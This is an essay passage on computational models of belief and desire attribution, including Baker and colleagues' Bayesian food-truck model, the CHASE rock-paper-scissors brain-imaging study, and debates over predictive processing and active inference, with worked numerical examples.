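Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, built a computational-level model of how people attribute beliefs and desires. In their main example, a student goes to buy lunch from a food truck. The campus has two parking spots, and the trucks that might be there sell Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Observers tend to conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had believed the Mexican truck was behind the building, although that truck never appears.

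The model assumes that people are roughly rational. They update their beliefs when they see something new, and they usually choose the action that gets them what they want for the least effort. If you knew what the student believed and wanted, you could calculate how likely he was to take each path. An observer has to reason in the other direction, from the path to the beliefs and desires, and can do so with Bayes' rule. For a single action *A*, the formula is

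Pr(*B*, *D*, *P*, *S* | *A*) ∝ Pr(*A* | *B*₁, *D*) × Pr(*B*₁ | *P*, *B*₀) × Pr(*P* | *S*) × Pr(*B*₀, *D*, *S*),

where *S* is the situation, *P* is what the student sees, *D* is what he wants, and *B* stands for his beliefs before (*B*₀) and after (*B*₁) he sees it. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Read from right to left, the formula multiplies how plausible a combination of beliefs, desires and circumstances was at the start, how likely he was to see *P* in that situation, how likely he was to believe *B*₁ after seeing it, and how likely he then was to do *A*.

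An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the student prefers either Mexican or Korean food and believes either that the Mexican truck is in the far spot or that the spot is empty, with all four combinations equally likely. If he prefers Mexican food and believes the truck is there, he will walk past the Korean truck 90% of the time. Otherwise he will do so 10% of the time. You then see him walk past it.

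| He prefers | He believes the far spot holds | Starting probability | Chance of walking past | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | the Mexican truck | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 75% |
| Mexican | nothing | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 8.3% |
| Korean | the Mexican truck | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 8.3% |
| Korean | nothing | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 8.3% |

The products add up to 0.3, and dividing each by this total gives the final column. Adding the relevant rows gives an 83% chance that he prefers Mexican food and an 83% chance that he believed the Mexican truck was there. The two conclusions depend on each other. If you learn that he prefers Mexican food, the probability that he believed the truck was there rises to 90%. If you learn that he prefers Korean food, it falls to 50%, because his walk is then no evidence of what he believed.

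Baker and colleagues tested the full model in two experiments. In one, 16 adults watched 73 short animations like the story of the student and rated what he wanted and what he had believed at the start. In the other, 176 people saw the path someone took in search of a favourite food cart, and had to work out the locations of three carts that only that person could see. The table shows how closely four models' predictions correlated with people's average judgements, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

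| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes that people know all the facts | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Assumes that walking costs no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, but a rule about movement that doesn't refer to minds (bottom row) matched the belief ratings equally well. That rule needed weights fitted separately to each experiment, ten in one and 48 in the other, and it did much worse on desires and hidden carts. The full model's high figure for desires also reflects differences between seven general types of scene. Within a type, the model's predictions for individual scenes hardly helped to explain people's ratings of desire.

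Baker and colleagues do not claim that people consider every combination of belief and desire at once. An observer might first work out what the student wants, treating all his possible beliefs as equally likely, and then use the answer to work out what he believes. The model is compatible with both theory-theory and simulation theory, since observers could use either method to estimate how likely each path is.

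The model describes people observing the student on the screen, who, like Maxi, had no beliefs of his own. Baker and colleagues point out that it could be right about observers even if the people they observe are not rational. In this respect, it is a precise version of part of folk psychology.

Gurney and Marsella (*The Theory of Mind Utility*, 2026) object that such models generally take beliefs as given without explaining how people form them. In their example, Sam sees a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She will think it contains chocolate, unless a friend she trusts has told her to ignore the label. The objection is partly unfair to Baker and colleagues, whose formula includes a term for how seeing something changes a belief. But the formula does not cover what people learn from one another, and to work out what Sam believes, an observer has to consider whom she trusts.

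### Guessing how an opponent thinks

*A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) connected a model of attribution with brain activity. Participants played many rounds of rock-paper-scissors. The safest strategy is to choose at random, but people are bad at this, so an attentive opponent can exploit their habits.

Suppose that Sally has been playing paper a lot. If she simply repeats herself, Anne should play scissors. But Sally may expect scissors and play rock, in which case Anne should play paper. Anne therefore has to work out how many steps ahead Sally is thinking, which economists call her level. Someone who repeats herself is at level 0, someone who plays the best reply to a level-0 player is at level 1, and so on. In the researchers' model, which they call CHASE, Anne does this as follows:

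1. She keeps track of how often each move has come up, giving more weight to recent rounds.
2. She works out how likely Sally would be to make each move at each level.
3. After seeing Sally's actual move, she uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each level.
4. She predicts Sally's next move by combining the predictions for all the levels, weighted by their probabilities, and usually picks the move that does best against it.

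Buergi and colleagues were most interested in the third step. They measured how much Anne changes her mind with a standard formula for the difference between two sets of probabilities:

update = Σ *B*new(*k*) × ln[*B*new(*k*) / *B*old(*k*)],

where *B*(*k*) is the probability she gives to level *k*, and Σ means adding up over all the levels. For example, suppose she thinks that Sally is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1. If Sally makes a move that a level-0 player would make 90% of the time and a level-1 player 10% of the time, Anne's probabilities change from 50% each to 90% and 10%, and the update is 0.37. If the move only shifts them to 60% and 40%, the update is 0.02.

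Altogether, 553 people played some version of the game. CHASE predicted their choices better than rival models, including one in which players repeat moves that have won and another in which they respond to the opponent's most frequent moves. For the main imaging study, the researchers scanned 50 young men and analysed the data from 48. Each man played against programs that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time, though he believed he was playing people in a nearby room.

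When the model implied a larger update, there was more activity in both temporoparietal junctions, the upper medial prefrontal cortex, and the front of the insula and neighbouring parts of the frontal lobe, and less activity in the lower medial prefrontal cortex. In a second sample of 46 men and women with a higher average age, the researchers found the effect again in the right temporoparietal junction and both insulae, but not in the left temporoparietal junction.

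They also tried to predict the size of the updates from brain activity alone:

1. They sorted each person's rounds into five groups, from the smallest updates to the largest, and averaged the brain activity within each group.
2. They trained an algorithm on these averages from everyone except one person.
3. The algorithm estimated the size of the updates from that person's five averages, and the researchers repeated the procedure for each participant.

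The estimates correlated with the model's figures at 0.82 on average, and at 0.67 when the same algorithm was applied to the second sample without further training. These are strong results for people whose data the algorithm had never processed. But each correlation is based on five averages, so the results do not mean that anyone could tell from a single round how much a player had changed his mind. The information was spread widely across the brain. Using only the regions associated with theory of mind reduced the correlation to 0.65, and the right temporoparietal junction alone did no better than chance.

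### Does the brain use the model?

Buergi and colleagues calculated the updates from the players' choices and then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with them. A match shows that something in the brain varies with the updates, but not that the brain calculates logarithms or even uses Bayes' rule. A player who merely counted how often each level had predicted the right move might change his mind in many of the same rounds.

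Other processes could also vary with the updates. The researchers checked that surprise at the opponent's move, winning, response times and gradual changes during a game did not explain their results. But the activity could still reflect changing one's mind about anything, not only about people. Researchers could test this by having participants learn which of three rules controls a slot machine, with updates of the same size. If the activity looked the same, it would be a mistake to call it a sign of mentalizing.

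Piccinini and Craver would consider CHASE a sketch of a mechanism, because the scans suggest roughly where the brain might carry out one of the model's steps, but not how neurons do so. A defender of psychology's autonomy could point out that CHASE explained the players' choices before anyone was scanned. Both can be right, because the choices leave open why players change their minds when they do, and the scans address that question.

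In one way, these recordings are more informative about belief than those of Jamali and colleagues. The players had real opinions about their opponent, whereas Tom was fictional, as were the beliefs that patients imagined having. The researchers inferred the players' opinions from their behavior, much as people ordinarily infer one another's beliefs. However, brain activity predicted how much an opinion changed better than it predicted what the opinion was. When the researchers tried to decode how many steps ahead a player was thinking, they were right at most 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

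### A brain that only predicts

Both models keep beliefs separate from desires, representing beliefs as probabilities and desires as the value of a lunch or a win. Andy Clark, the philosopher Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Karl Friston have done much to develop the theory of predictive processing, which seems to need only predictions.

According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and tries to reduce the error in its predictions. It can do this through perception, by changing a prediction to fit the world, or through action, by making the prediction come true, which Friston calls active inference. For example, you reach for a mug because your brain predicts that your hand is already there, and your muscles move the hand until the prediction is true.

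The brain gives a weight, or "precision", to the prediction and to the senses, and these weights determine whether it changes the prediction or moves the hand. In the simplest case, the brain's estimate is a weighted average. Suppose the brain predicts that your hand is 30 cm away, at the mug, while the senses indicate that the hand has not moved. With equal weights, the estimate is 15 cm. If the prediction has nine times the weight, the estimate is 27 cm, so the brain barely revises the prediction and removes most of the error by moving the hand.

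Dewhurst (2017), in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, argues that the brain's predictions differ from beliefs as philosophers usually understand them. We normally say that someone either believes it is raining or does not, whereas a predictive brain assigns a probability to rain. Many of its predictions are about edges and patches of light, which nobody would mention to explain an action. Hohwy suggests that some are closer to everyday beliefs, such as the prediction that a partly hidden cat is a whole cat.

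Desire is a harder problem. In predictive processing, a hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it will press the lever and will not be hungry. Maxi's desire for the chocolate and his belief that it is in the cupboard would then be states of the same kind. Folk psychology treats them as different, which philosophers often explain with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket does not match the shopper's list, he should change what is in the basket, but if it does not match the detective's list, the detective should change the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopper's, a difference that philosophers call direction of fit.

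Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that one prediction cannot function as both a belief and a desire at once. To make your hand move, the brain has to give the prediction so much weight that it largely ignores where the hand really is. Yet people can watch their hand as they reach and correct its path if something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues also point out that people with an addiction can feel strongly compelled to take a drug that they expect not to enjoy. This is easy to describe if wanting something differs from expecting it to be rewarding.

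In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) presses another objection to predictive coding, the dark room problem. A creature that only wanted to avoid errors in its predictions should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Defenders of the theory answer that animals also predict that they will be fed and will explore, so a dark room would soon produce errors. Klein thinks the proposed solutions either do not fit the evidence or would require too much computation.

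Clark replied in 2019 that a desire is a web of prior expectations, some of which lead to action. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, explain that for Clark these expectations are predictions about what one would observe if one acted in a certain way, and that with enough weight they produce the action that makes them true. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, also considers the division between belief and desire unnecessary and describes desire as an inference about which courses of action to rely on.

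Clark's reply explains how a prediction could lead to an action, but it does not fully answer Yon and colleagues. Someone who wants a mug has to know that she is not yet holding it. Her brain needs an estimate that it revises to fit the evidence about where her hand is, and a prediction that it does not revise to fit that evidence. Clark can call both predictions, but they differ as the detective's list differs from the shopper's.

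### How preferences came back

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) respond in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* by distinguishing two kinds of model. Models of how the brain controls movement contain nothing that corresponds to a desire, while models of how someone decides what to do contain preferences as well as beliefs. Junker and colleagues draw a similar distinction and think many writers have overlooked it.

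In the decision models, an agent compares possible courses of action by a quantity called expected free energy. In a simplified form, choosing the action with the lowest expected free energy means choosing the one with the highest score:

score = expected value of ln *P*(outcome) + expected gain in information,

where *P*(outcome) is higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Suppose that Maxi is 90% sure that the chocolate is in the cupboard and 10% sure that it is in the refrigerator, and that *P* is 0.8 for finding it and 0.2 for not finding it. Opening either door would tell him where it is, so the gain in information is the same for both and we can ignore it:

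- Cupboard: 0.9 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 = −0.36
- Refrigerator: 0.1 × ln 0.8 + 0.9 × ln 0.2 = −1.47

He opens the cupboard. If he stopped wanting chocolate, *P* would be 0.5 for both outcomes and he would have no reason to prefer either door, but he would be just as sure where the chocolate was. If his mother told him she had moved it, his belief would change but his preference would not. Belief and preference can vary separately here, as belief and desire do in everyday explanations.

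Some writers call preferences "prior beliefs" because they have the mathematical form of probabilities. But the 0.8 does not mean that Maxi is 80% sure of finding chocolate, since he could have the same preference even if he knew there was none in the house. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper about artificial agents, treats such preferences as what an agent wants and separates them from what the agent believes. This seems right, because preferences and beliefs can be written in the same notation and still serve different purposes.

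Junker and colleagues conclude that supporters of predictive processing have to choose between a theory with only one kind of state, which does not explain everything people do, and a theory that explains more but includes desires. If they choose the second, predictive processing does not undermine the distinction between belief and desire.

Smith and colleagues are therefore right that these models are compatible with folk psychology. But the models contain preferences because their designers included them, so this compatibility is not evidence that people's brains contain separate preferences. *Active Inference* also states that if an agent acts unexpectedly, the cause is an unusual preference, a mistaken belief or another wrong assumption, and never the way it makes decisions. An interpreter who applied this to people could defend any attribution of a belief or desire by adding another.

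### Are the models' beliefs really beliefs?

In principle, one model could explain what Maxi does, match what an observer thinks he believes, and predict how his brain activity changes. That would bring the two accounts much closer together, because everyday explanations would describe the model's variables and neuroscientists would describe how the brain realizes them. So far, separate experiments have tested different parts of such a model. Baker and colleagues tested observers' judgments about imaginary people. Buergi and colleagues tested players' choices and brain activity, but not whether observers would attribute the same opinions to the players as the model did.

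The beliefs in these models are also simpler than everyday ones. Baker and colleagues say it is an open question whether their model could represent a belief such as Harold's, that the morning star is beautiful but less so than the evening star, when both are the planet Venus. Their model represents a belief by assigning probabilities to possible situations, and there is no possible situation in which Venus is less beautiful than itself. Everyday attributions can handle such beliefs, as they do with Lois Lane's beliefs about Superman and Clark Kent.

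Another difference is that the models' beliefs come in degrees. People do say they are fairly sure of something, but they also treat many beliefs as simply true and reason from them. It is hard to turn degrees of belief into plain beliefs with a rule such as "to believe something is to give it a probability above 95%". In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, this rule implies that you believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together, those beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which you know is false. Dewhurst mentions that the philosopher Richard Pettigrew has considered keeping both notions of belief.

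Scientists who use these models often avoid claiming that the models describe everyday beliefs. Yon and colleagues write about "belief-like" states, which can include patterns of activity in the visual system that the person is unaware of. Gurney and Marsella use the same word to leave open whether the states they describe are beliefs in the philosopher's sense. A dispositionalist would want to know whether a variable in a model corresponds to a state that comes with the other dispositions we expect of a believer.

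There is some evidence of this wider kind for CHASE. The researchers used only players' moves to estimate how many steps ahead they were thinking, yet players also took slightly longer to respond when the estimate was higher. A better test would be to interrupt the game and ask a player what he expects his opponent to do and why. If his answer, response time and next move fitted the same estimate, a dispositionalist would have good reason to say that the estimate described his belief, even if the activity behind that belief was spread across his whole brain.
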